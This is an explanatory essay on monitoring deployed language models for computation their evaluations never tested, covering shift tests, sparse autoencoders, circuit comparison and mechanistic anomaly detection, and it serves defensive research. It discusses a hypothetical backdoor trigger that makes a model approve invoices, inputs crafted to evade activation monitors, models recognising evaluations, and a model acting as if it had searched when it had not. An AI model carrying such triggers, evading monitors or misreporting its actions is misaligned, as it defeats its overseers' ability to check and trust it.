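# Detecting When Deployed AI Models Compute in Ways Their Evaluations Never Tested

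## What an evaluation result assumes about later use

Developers test a language model before release by running it on a set of inputs and scoring its responses for accuracy, harmfulness or some other property. After release, users send different inputs, so developers must infer from the score how the model performs in deployment traffic (the inputs a model receives in real use, with its responses). Two bodies of research examine whether that inference still holds. Statisticians compare the new inputs with the old ones, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, compare how the model processes the two sets. Both use the recorded evaluation inputs and outputs as the reference set, the standard for judging deployment traffic.

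*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that predictive benchmarking assumes the evaluation data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If deployment traffic comes from the same distribution, the average test score estimates the average score in use, and the error shrinks as the test grows. Nobody has such a distribution for open-ended conversation. Defining a probability measure over all possible prompts gives no reason to expect future users to follow it, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out. The developer has to say which population of interactions the test represents and why that population fits the intended use.

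Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three requirements for inferring deployment behavior from an evaluation: enough data to tell a real difference from noise, test inputs that represent deployment inputs, and a pass that reflects a general property of the model and not just success on those particular items. A bigger test helps mainly with the first. If a test of n prompts produces no harmful response, that result is [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ times as likely under a true harm rate of p₁ as under a lower rate p₀. With 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is about 0.07, which is good evidence for the lower rate. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it is 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Applying either figure to deployment still requires assuming that harm is as common there as in the test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences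 Do Not Compose*, adds that each step from benchmark to real-world claim can be sound while the whole chain fails, because what one step establishes differs from what the next step assumes.

Ordinary evaluations often don't look much like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked a separate instance of GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts was an evaluation or real traffic. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the evaluations seem to have been recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

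The team then tried to fix this by taking real conversations from an earlier release, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next response. The misbehaviour rates they measured this way had a correlation of 0.91, on a log scale, with the rates after release. They still underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and they treat every forecast as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

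Matching an evaluation to later use by topic is a much weaker safeguard than matching it to real conversations. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits (44 + 22 =) and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. All four formats fall under the topic "arithmetic", so an evaluator who matched by topic and tested only digits would have greatly overestimated the models' accuracy for an Italian user who writes numbers as words. These were base models with at most 32 billion parameters and no training as assistants, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

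### Layers, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this path as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. In the prompt "44 + 22 =", the activation at the equals sign at first encodes little more than that symbol. Later layers add information about the two numbers, and eventually whatever the model needs to predict "66".

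Single entries in an activation are hard to interpret, apparently because models represent more concepts than an activation has entries. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features match a concept people can name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which uses a related kind of dictionary, reports a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The rewriting loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rewritten using a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well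 as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A list of active features also doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To find these links, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a monitor can't be expected to produce a clear circuit diagram for every input.

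Cruder circuits are easier to get, and de Varda and colleagues used them to investigate the drop in accuracy. For each model and format, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's own answer and kept the top 1% of units as the circuit. They then divided the number of units shared by the digit and word circuits by the number in at least one of them. The result averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and the languages ranked in the same order by accuracy. Much of the circuit therefore differed between digits and words, even though the sums were the same.

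### Four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar relative to the reference set, and so can the computation it sets off.

| | Familiar computation | New computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A rephrased sum | A hidden trigger in an ordinary prompt |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A new language, handled by the same arithmetic | A new task that needs new steps |

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and, separately, a conversational question asking for the same sum in one word. They found the same set of addition features active for both prompts.

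A model can also use a familiar computation on very unfamiliar text. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended, and in academic citations, where the year of publication follows from the journal's volume number and founding date. The evidence across languages is more mixed. When the same researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual were active in all three. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that matter for mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi, in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, and found partial overlap, mostly in the middle layers. Given these results and the Italian sums, whether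 a model uses the same computation for arithmetic in a new language has to be established for each model, and perhaps for each way of writing numbers.

Safety researchers worry most about backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that appear only when a hidden trigger is present. Suppose a model checks invoices properly, except that it approves any invoice containing the phrase "as agreed last spring". An invoice with that phrase looks like thousands of others. If the invoice is valid, the model is correct to approve it, and only its reason for doing so is abnormal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) states the defender's problem formally. The defender has the trained model, knows nothing about its training, and holds a trusted set, a reference set on which the model not only answers correctly but also works in the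 normal way. The defender must decide whether each new output came from the same mechanisms that the model uses on the trusted set, which requires some account of what makes two mechanisms the same.

New tasks rarely require entirely new computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses its usual features for 4 + 5, plus others that respond to the type of expression and cause the model to use 9 as an intermediate step instead of outputting it as the answer. An evaluation containing only one-step sums would have tested only part of this computation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding, in which a small set of attention connections was enough for direct sums but failed on word problems and code.

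An input-space test, which looks only at the inputs or at another model's encoding of them, can detect the bottom row of the table but cannot tell its two cells apart. It will probably also miss the invoice. An internal signal, meaning any quantity that comes from the monitored model's own activations, gradients or parameters, could in principle separate all four cells. But the input text determines a model's activations, so two prompts that trigger different computations must differ as text, and a well-targeted enough test of the text could find the difference. The hope for internal signals is that the model's own processing amplifies the effect of the four words that change its computation and reduces the effect of the irrelevant change of language.

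### Harm is a separate question

Any of the four cases may be harmless. A new task may call for new steps that the model carries out correctly. A model can also do damage with familiar inputs and familiar computation, if it repeats a mistake that the scorers missed in the test. A harmful shift is a change in traffic that makes the model behave worse, but most detectors look for a broader range of changes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that detecting a shift in the data does not show how it affects the model. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes shift detectors for raising false alarms when the data change without any loss of performance.

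The arithmetic experiments link the kind of computation a model uses to the quality of its answer, though only in a narrow domain. A model almost always got a sum written in words wrong when it made little use of its digit circuit. It was right more often when it used the circuit, but still far from always, and De Varda and colleagues conclude that failure is easier to predict than success. They also report that the model's uncertainty about its next token, a much simpler measure, predicted correctness about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian. A circuit taken from sums the model cannot solve predicted nothing useful about other formats, so resemblance to the reference set is reassuring only if the model was working properly on that set.

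### Judging one input or a window

A monitor can judge each input separately. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses the usual method, which records activations on trusted prompts, fits a detector to their distribution, and scores each new input by how anomalous it is. Three numbers describe how well such scores work. In an example with ten inputs, the five normal ones score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the five anomalous ones score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and the monitor raises an alarm at 6 or above.

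- The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm. Here only the input scoring 8 does so, which makes 1 in 5, or 20%.
- Power is the probability of an alarm when the thing sought is present. Four of the five anomalous inputs reach 6, so the estimate is 80%.
- AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Of the 25 possible pairs, the anomalous input wins 21, which gives 0.84. Chance is 0.5.

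Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarms but cuts power to 40%. The AUROC stays at 0.84 because it does not depend on the threshold or on how rare anomalies are. In deployment, anomalies may be very rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, the original threshold produces about 250 false alarms for every true alarm.

The alternative is to test a window, a batch of consecutive deployment inputs, as a whole. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for this on image data and got the best results with two-sample tests, which check whether two batches plausibly come from the same distribution. Testing a window can reveal changes that no single input shows, such as Italian prompts rising from 2% of the evaluation to 20% of this week's traffic, even though each prompt resembles some in the evaluation. But one triggered prompt among 10,000, as in the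 invoice example, barely moves any average, so only a monitor that scores inputs individually has much chance of catching it. For windows, the false alarm rate is the share of normal periods that raise an alarm, rather than the share of normal inputs.

An operator who relies on a monitor needs to know in advance how often it will raise false alarms on normal traffic, which varies from week to week. The monitor also needs to detect changes that affect only a small share of traffic, and to do so soon after they begin. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses these needs with a running hypothesis test that caps the probability of an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred and tries to shorten the average delay when one has. An alarm should also come with the inputs that best explain it, because someone then has to judge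 the harm; Rabanser and colleagues treat finding such examples and gauging the damage as separate tasks. All this has to work with few or no correct answers to check against, since in deployment these arrive late or never. A monitor that uses an internal signal also needs evidence that the signal tracks the model's computation and not merely the wording of the prompts, because otherwise a test on the prompts would do the same job with less compute.

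## Choosing the reference and defining a different computation

An operator can recognise new computation only by comparing it with a record of the model's computation during evaluation. That record needs to cover the model's full context, not just the evaluation prompts and answers, because activations depend on all of it. The context includes the template around the user's message, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), descriptions of the tools the model can call, the results those tools return, and whatever the model has already written. A difference in any of these between evaluation and deployment can change the activations even when the model does the task in the same way.

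Prompt format is the clearest case. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The probe was trained on benchmark questions and users' chat messages, and it separated the two almost perfectly. But when another model rewrote the chat messages as benchmark questions, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect. When the training data contained both sources in both formats, the error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. The original probe had learned to detect layout, and a monitor that compares exam-style evaluations with chat traffic could raise alarms for the same reason. Devbunova tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, but *A Probe Direction Is a Property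 of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a related problem. It found that directions built from two framings of the same concept agree much less than directions built from one framing with different items. A reference set therefore needs several framings of each task as well as many items.

Differences in length can also distort the comparison. Devbunova's benchmark prompts had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so the two groups had to be matched for length before they could be meaningfully compared. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks failed on long ones. This is partly because averaging a probe's score over all tokens dilutes the signal from a harmful passage. A passage of 100 tokens makes up half of a 200-token prompt but a thousandth of a 100,000-token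 one. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead worked better on long prompts, though the move from single prompts to conversations remained only partly solved.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that this move can fail badly. It tested probes that detect whether a request leaves out necessary information. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.55 on conversations, where 0.5 is chance. A score far below chance means that the signal had reversed. Probes trained on conversations reached at least 0.925, so the activations still contained the information, but in a direction 57 to 81 degrees away from the one learned from single questions. The model's own replies caused part of this rotation.

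*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) isolated the effect of those replies by giving a chat model conversations in a fixed format and changing only whether the assistant's turns came from that model or another one. The activation directions that track how surprising each token is, and how uncertain the model is about the next, were nearly perpendicular between the two cases. Across model families, uncertainty about the next token was three to four times lower when a model continued its own text. This complicates evaluations that use transcripts with prewritten assistant turns. It may also affect OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in the previous section, because the new model reads replies written by an earlier release. Two releases from one company may resemble each other more than the unrelated models in this experiment, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

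The system prompt had a smaller effect of the same kind. When G. and Lindsey used it to assign personas, a model was most certain when reading text it had written under its current persona. None of these experiments isolates the effect of tools. But tool descriptions and results add text that neither the user nor the model wrote, often long and rigidly formatted, so there is good reason to expect an effect.

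The safest record is therefore the complete token sequence, marked to show which parts came from the developer, the user, the model and the tools, along with the model version and sampling settings. An operator can then compare short chats with short chats and tool sessions with tool sessions. If deployment includes long tool sessions and the evaluation had none, the operator can see that gap from the records alone, without an internal signal. But if a new task also makes conversations longer, strict matching on length may discard the inputs that matter.

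### Four definitions

Once the conditions match, the operator still has to decide which remaining differences count as a different computation. Researchers use four working definitions, which give different results for the model from the previous section that approves any invoice containing "as agreed last spring".

- An unusual activation. The activation on the triggered invoice lies far from those in the reference set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the attraction of such signals, which is that they can mark an episode as anomalous without a full account of the model's reasoning or a guess about the trigger. But an activation also encodes format and length, so a large distance may have nothing to do with how the model decides. A small distance is not conclusive either, because attackers can craft inputs that produce harmful behaviour with normal-looking activations, as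 *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* points out.
- A feature never active before. If the dictionary has a feature for the trigger phrase, it may be active for the first time, and its label tells the operator where to look. This definition finds new ingredients only. A trigger that works through a new combination of familiar features would escape it.
- A different circuit. The connections that lead from the phrase to the approval differ from those that lead from a correct total to an approval. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a different computation, but it is hard to establish.
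- An output that trusted examples do not account for. On the trusted set, approvals depend on such things as amounts and purchase orders, and none of these explains why the model approved this invoice.

### Christiano's account of normal reasons

The idea of checking an output against trusted examples comes from Paul Christiano's (2022) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment theory group. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, the model again predicts an image of the diamond, but this time because a thief will have replaced it with a fake.

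The function f runs the model on an input and returns a number that measures one property of the output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On a data set D, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons, meaning those that explain the variation of f on D, and how much comes from new ones. The aim is to detect when the model handles x* unusually, whether or not x* itself is unusual.

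The data set may contain a few bad cases that nobody noticed, so Christiano adds a tolerance, ε. In the simplest version, the model's output can occur for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N on D, and the bad reasons make up at most a fraction ε of the total probability. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the total could then be the complete set of good reasons. For a new input, the detector finds the candidate set that explains the least of the output and flags the input if that set explains too little.

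Suppose 70% of invoice approvals in the trusted set happen because the invoice matches a purchase order, 29.5% because a standing contract covers it, and 0.5% for some third reason. With ε at 1%, every candidate set must include purchase orders and contracts, so approvals made for those reasons pass. A candidate set can leave out the third reason, so the detector flags any approval made for that reason, even a legitimate one. Lowering ε to 0.1% would let these approvals pass, but only an operator with very clean trusted data could justify that.

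Christiano considers false alarms from rare reasons manageable and worries more about good outputs that have new reasons. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the training data, a plan in which guards stop a thief keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. One proposed remedy adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether guards stop a thief or no thief comes, both sensors register the diamond because it is there, while a thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

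The definition also depends on the notion of an "explanation", and ARC stated in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate account of what that means. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead measures whether small changes to the model's parameters affect the new output and the trusted examples together. This makes the definition usable, but the measurement is a proxy for explanation.

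In Christiano's account, the normal and abnormal reasons need not use separate parts of the model. In one suggested test case, a model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It may do so because it represents the first statement as true, or because it represents the second as true. Both cases could involve much the same components, so comparing circuits might show no difference. Comparing circuits can also show a difference when the reason is the same.

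### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varied word frequency to change the input without changing the task. Each of their prompts is a string of unrelated words: five words, a target, ten distractors, and then the same five words again. The model has to continue with the target, whether the words are common or rare. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the public training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and added a control condition that sampled words according to their frequency. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the bands.

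They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted a circuit for each of the five conditions three times, using fresh prompts each time. Their method treats a model as a network of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately, with connections called edges between them. It removes an edge if replacing its signal with the signal from a scrambled prompt barely changes the output. The remaining edges form the circuit, which in the largest model averaged 2.8% of all edges.

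The circuits seemed to specialise when judged by their structure. In every model, two circuits shared slightly more edges if they came from the same band. In the largest model, the overlap (shared edges divided by edges in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all models above 70 million parameters. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands reached 71.7% on the rarer ones. These results could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for rare words.

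The transfer test gave a different result. It starts with the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions, adds the extra edges from one band's circuit, and measures how much accuracy improves on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average improvement on the other bands divided by the improvement on the band's own prompts. It is 1 if the extra edges help the other bands as much as their own, and near 0 if they help only their own. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band's own prompts and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the 70M model, which was already poor at the task. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M.

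Redundancy probably explains the structural differences. If several routes through the model do the same job, small chance differences determine which one survives pruning. Repeated extractions from a single band support this explanation. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet circuits performed as well on another run's test prompts as on their own.

Makou and colleagues also intervened on the models by replacing the activation at the final token of one prompt with the activation from a prompt in another band. In models above 70M parameters, the output switched to the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swapping across bands rather than within one changed that rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. The same kind of swap in the earliest layers never switched the output, so the test depends on what the activation contains.

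As a positive control, to check that the method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. After one cue the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse, which confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model. The full procedure found the difference in all six. Overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06. The setting resembles a backdoor, since one token switches the computation while the rest of the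 prompt stays the same. But it is a very clean example, and the researchers do not claim that their method would catch competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

The transfer test can also miss small effects. Depending on the model, it had 80% power only for an own-band advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. It measured an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to their way of disabling edges, because it vanished when they set the disabled signals to zero. But zeroing the signals also left the three largest models near chance, which weakens that evidence because accuracy was too low for much of a difference to appear. A gentler method, which substituted average signals, also gave no significant advantage. The experiment therefore rules out a large specialisation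 by word frequency, but not a small one.

Frequency did change how early the models settled on their answer, which happened 78 to 90% of the way through their layers for rare words and 61 to 72% for common ones. A monitor that looks for unusual activations at a middle layer might therefore flag a batch of rare words, even though the model apparently copies them by the same mechanism as common ones.

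### How far the result extends

A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are", also gave high transfer between frequency bands, with efficiencies of 94 to 99%. Other changes to the input have larger effects. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of prompts within four tasks and tested 136 pairs of variants in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, the circuit extracted from each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. One task lists objects and the boxes that hold them, then asks what one of the boxes contains. A circuit extracted from questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on such questions, but only 27%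 on questions about the eighth.

So one task can involve several mechanisms, and changing a prompt's structure seems more likely to bring in a different mechanism than changing its vocabulary. Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may just overlap. Rai and colleagues also estimated noise by resampling the test prompts without extracting each circuit again, so their estimate omits the variation that Makou and colleagues found to be large.

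In their other experiment, they extracted a single circuit from an even mixture of additions and questions about boxes. It recovered 92% of performance on the additions and 70% on the box questions, although the circuit for additions alone was useless for the box questions. A circuit that reproduces behaviour on a broad evaluation may therefore combine several mechanisms. An operator who treats it as the one normal mechanism could miss a shift from one of them to another.

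The level of detail also matters, because a monitor may mistake a new task for a familiar one if it uses coarse circuits, or flag every input as new if it uses fine ones. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. But disabling another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. With circuits built from individual neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 points and the recurring share fell to 3.9%. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

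The method used to find a circuit can affect the result more than the task does. Li and Subramani used two standard ways of scoring components on the same task and got circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits for different tasks found by a single method had an overlap of 0.56. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared the ten top-ranked attention heads in two versions of a model and got an overlap of 0.666. Many heads had tied scores, and when the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

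Given this evidence, the low overlap between the circuits for digits and for number words in the previous section's arithmetic results does not by itself show that the models used different mechanisms. The association between use of the digit circuit and correct answers is stronger evidence.

All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and narrow tasks with short answers. Nobody has shown that the results hold for the strongest current systems in long conversations. Extracting the 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten per circuit, for models that are tiny by current standards. Circuit comparison therefore takes too much compute to run on every input, though it can help investigate an alarm.

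### Checks for a claim of difference

Before telling anyone that deployment traffic triggers a different computation, an operator who has matched the recorded conditions should make these checks.

1. Repeat the extraction. The difference between evaluation and deployment has to exceed the difference between runs on the same kind of input. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. Sheng and Fu add that researchers should report how they broke ties and how much overlap random selection would give.
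2. Test transfer in both directions. The circuit from the evaluation should fail on the deployment inputs, and the operator should state the smallest failure that the test could have detected. The test should keep only the edges in the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of every component that the circuit touches, which raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core in the Pythia models by 22 to 85 percentage points and hid its gaps.
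3. Intervene on the supposedly new part. Disabling it should damage the new behaviour and spare the old. Sheng and Fu did this with a model trained to choose steps in short logical proofs. They disabled the components that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in circuits for the single rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, and stayed at 99.5% or higher on the single rules. A second way of disabling components guards against effects that come from the intervention itself.
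4. Run the whole procedure on a known difference. A copy of the monitored model with a planted backdoor would be a closer match than a tiny transformer. Christiano proposed backdoors as a test because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms and make it easy to tell whether a detection method works. Planted mechanisms may be easier to separate than natural ones, so the control should also include ordinary cases in which a model reaches the same answer for two different reasons.

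## Testing the prompts for shift without looking inside the model

Comparing prompts takes much less work than comparing circuits. An operator needs only the recorded evaluation prompts, a window of deployment prompts, and a test of whether the two sets differ by more than chance. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) recommends starting from the observable record because internal representations are specific to each model and often inaccessible. The standard procedure has four steps.

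1. Encode the prompts. A separate embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. These vectors often have several hundred entries. The operator may compress them to a few dozen, using a method fitted on other prompts so that it treats both sets alike.
2. Choose a two-sample test and a significance level, usually 5%, before seeing any results. The level is the false alarm rate the operator accepts when both sets come from the same distribution.
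3. Correct for multiple tests. If the operator tests each entry of the vector separately, each test has to meet a stricter level.
4. Decide. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The operator raises an alarm if the p-value is below the corrected level.

### One dimension at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles each dimension of the vectors separately. F_ref(z) is the share of reference prompts whose value in that dimension is at most z, and F_dep(z) is the same share for the deployment prompts. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

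D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_dep(z)|

With n reference prompts and m deployment prompts, a test at level α raises an alarm when D exceeds approximately

√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

With 1,000 prompts on each side, the critical distance for a single dimension tested at 5% is 1.358 × 0.0447, or about 0.061. If the operator used that distance for 32 independent dimensions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, and raises the critical distance to about 0.085. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the dimensions are related. The test would then raise an alarm if, for example, 40% of evaluation prompts and 49% of deployment prompts fell below the same value in one dimension.

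With the correction, testing 384 dimensions instead of 32 would raise the critical distance only to 0.098. The number of prompts matters more. With 10,000 prompts on each side and 32 dimensions, the critical distance falls to 0.027. A test with 1,000 prompts on each side will usually miss a new kind of prompt that makes up 5% of the traffic, however strange those prompts are, because they can open a true gap of at most 0.05 in any dimension, which is below the critical distance.

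### All dimensions together

Two sets of prompts can match in every dimension and still differ in how the dimensions combine. If the evaluation had long coding prompts and short cooking prompts, and deployment had the reverse, both topic and length would look unchanged when tested separately. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is 1 when two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between points. For reference vectors x and deployment vectors y, the estimate is

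MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two averages run over pairs of different prompts within one set, and the third runs over pairs across the sets. If nothing has changed, a reference prompt resembles deployment prompts as much as it resembles other reference prompts, and the terms cancel on average. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) describes MMD geometrically, as the distance between two points that each represent a distribution. To get a p-value, the operator pools the prompts, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and counts how often the new sets give a value at least as large as the original one. Because the method compares all pairs, the computation required grows with the square of the number of prompts.

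The third option is to train a classifier to tell reference prompts from deployment prompts. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure: label the two sets 0 and 1, shuffle them together, train on one part, measure accuracy on the rest, and compare that accuracy with chance. If the sets come from the same distribution, accuracy on n held-out prompts varies around ½ with a variance of 1/(4n). With 1,000 prompts from each source and half of them held out, accuracy above 52.6% raises an alarm at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

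Φ[(ε√n − ½Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% therefore gives 94% power, and one with 52% gives 35%. The classifier also shows which prompts it most confidently assigns to deployment, which gives the operator somewhere to start looking.

Accuracy discards useful information, though. Suppose that 5% of deployment prompts are of a new kind and the classifier recognises them perfectly. Among 1,000 held-out prompts, half of them from deployment, it picks out 25 and labels the rest as reference. It gets 525 right, and 52.5% is just too low to raise an alarm. Yet if nothing had changed, the chance that all 25 prompts came from deployment would be about 1 in 34 million. In simulations for *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016) found that tests based on accuracy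 detected differences less often than tests that compare the two groups directly. An operator who trains such a classifier should probably test whether its scores differ between the two groups, as well as testing its accuracy.

### The 2018 comparison on images

The best-known comparison of these methods, *Failing Loudly* by Rabanser and colleagues, predates today's language models. It used two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects. The researchers added noise, rotated and zoomed images, removed examples of one class, and made adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. The changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images, or of one class. The researchers then tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level, repeating each test on five random splits. The table gives the share of shifts that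 several combinations detected.

| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Classifier test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that compressed each image to 32 numbers, gave the best representation for MMD at most sample sizes. A simpler method performed best overall. It applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with Bonferroni correction to an image classifier's ten class probabilities. Even so, when a shift affected only 10% of the images, this method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% of the time with 1,000.

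Those ten probabilities came from the model whose inputs the researchers were monitoring, so the winning method falls between an input-space test and an internal signal. It needs no access to the middle layers, but it depends on how the model processed the image. This is an early hint that a model's own processing can make a shift easier to find. The result doesn't carry over directly to chat, where a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step rather than to ten fixed classes.

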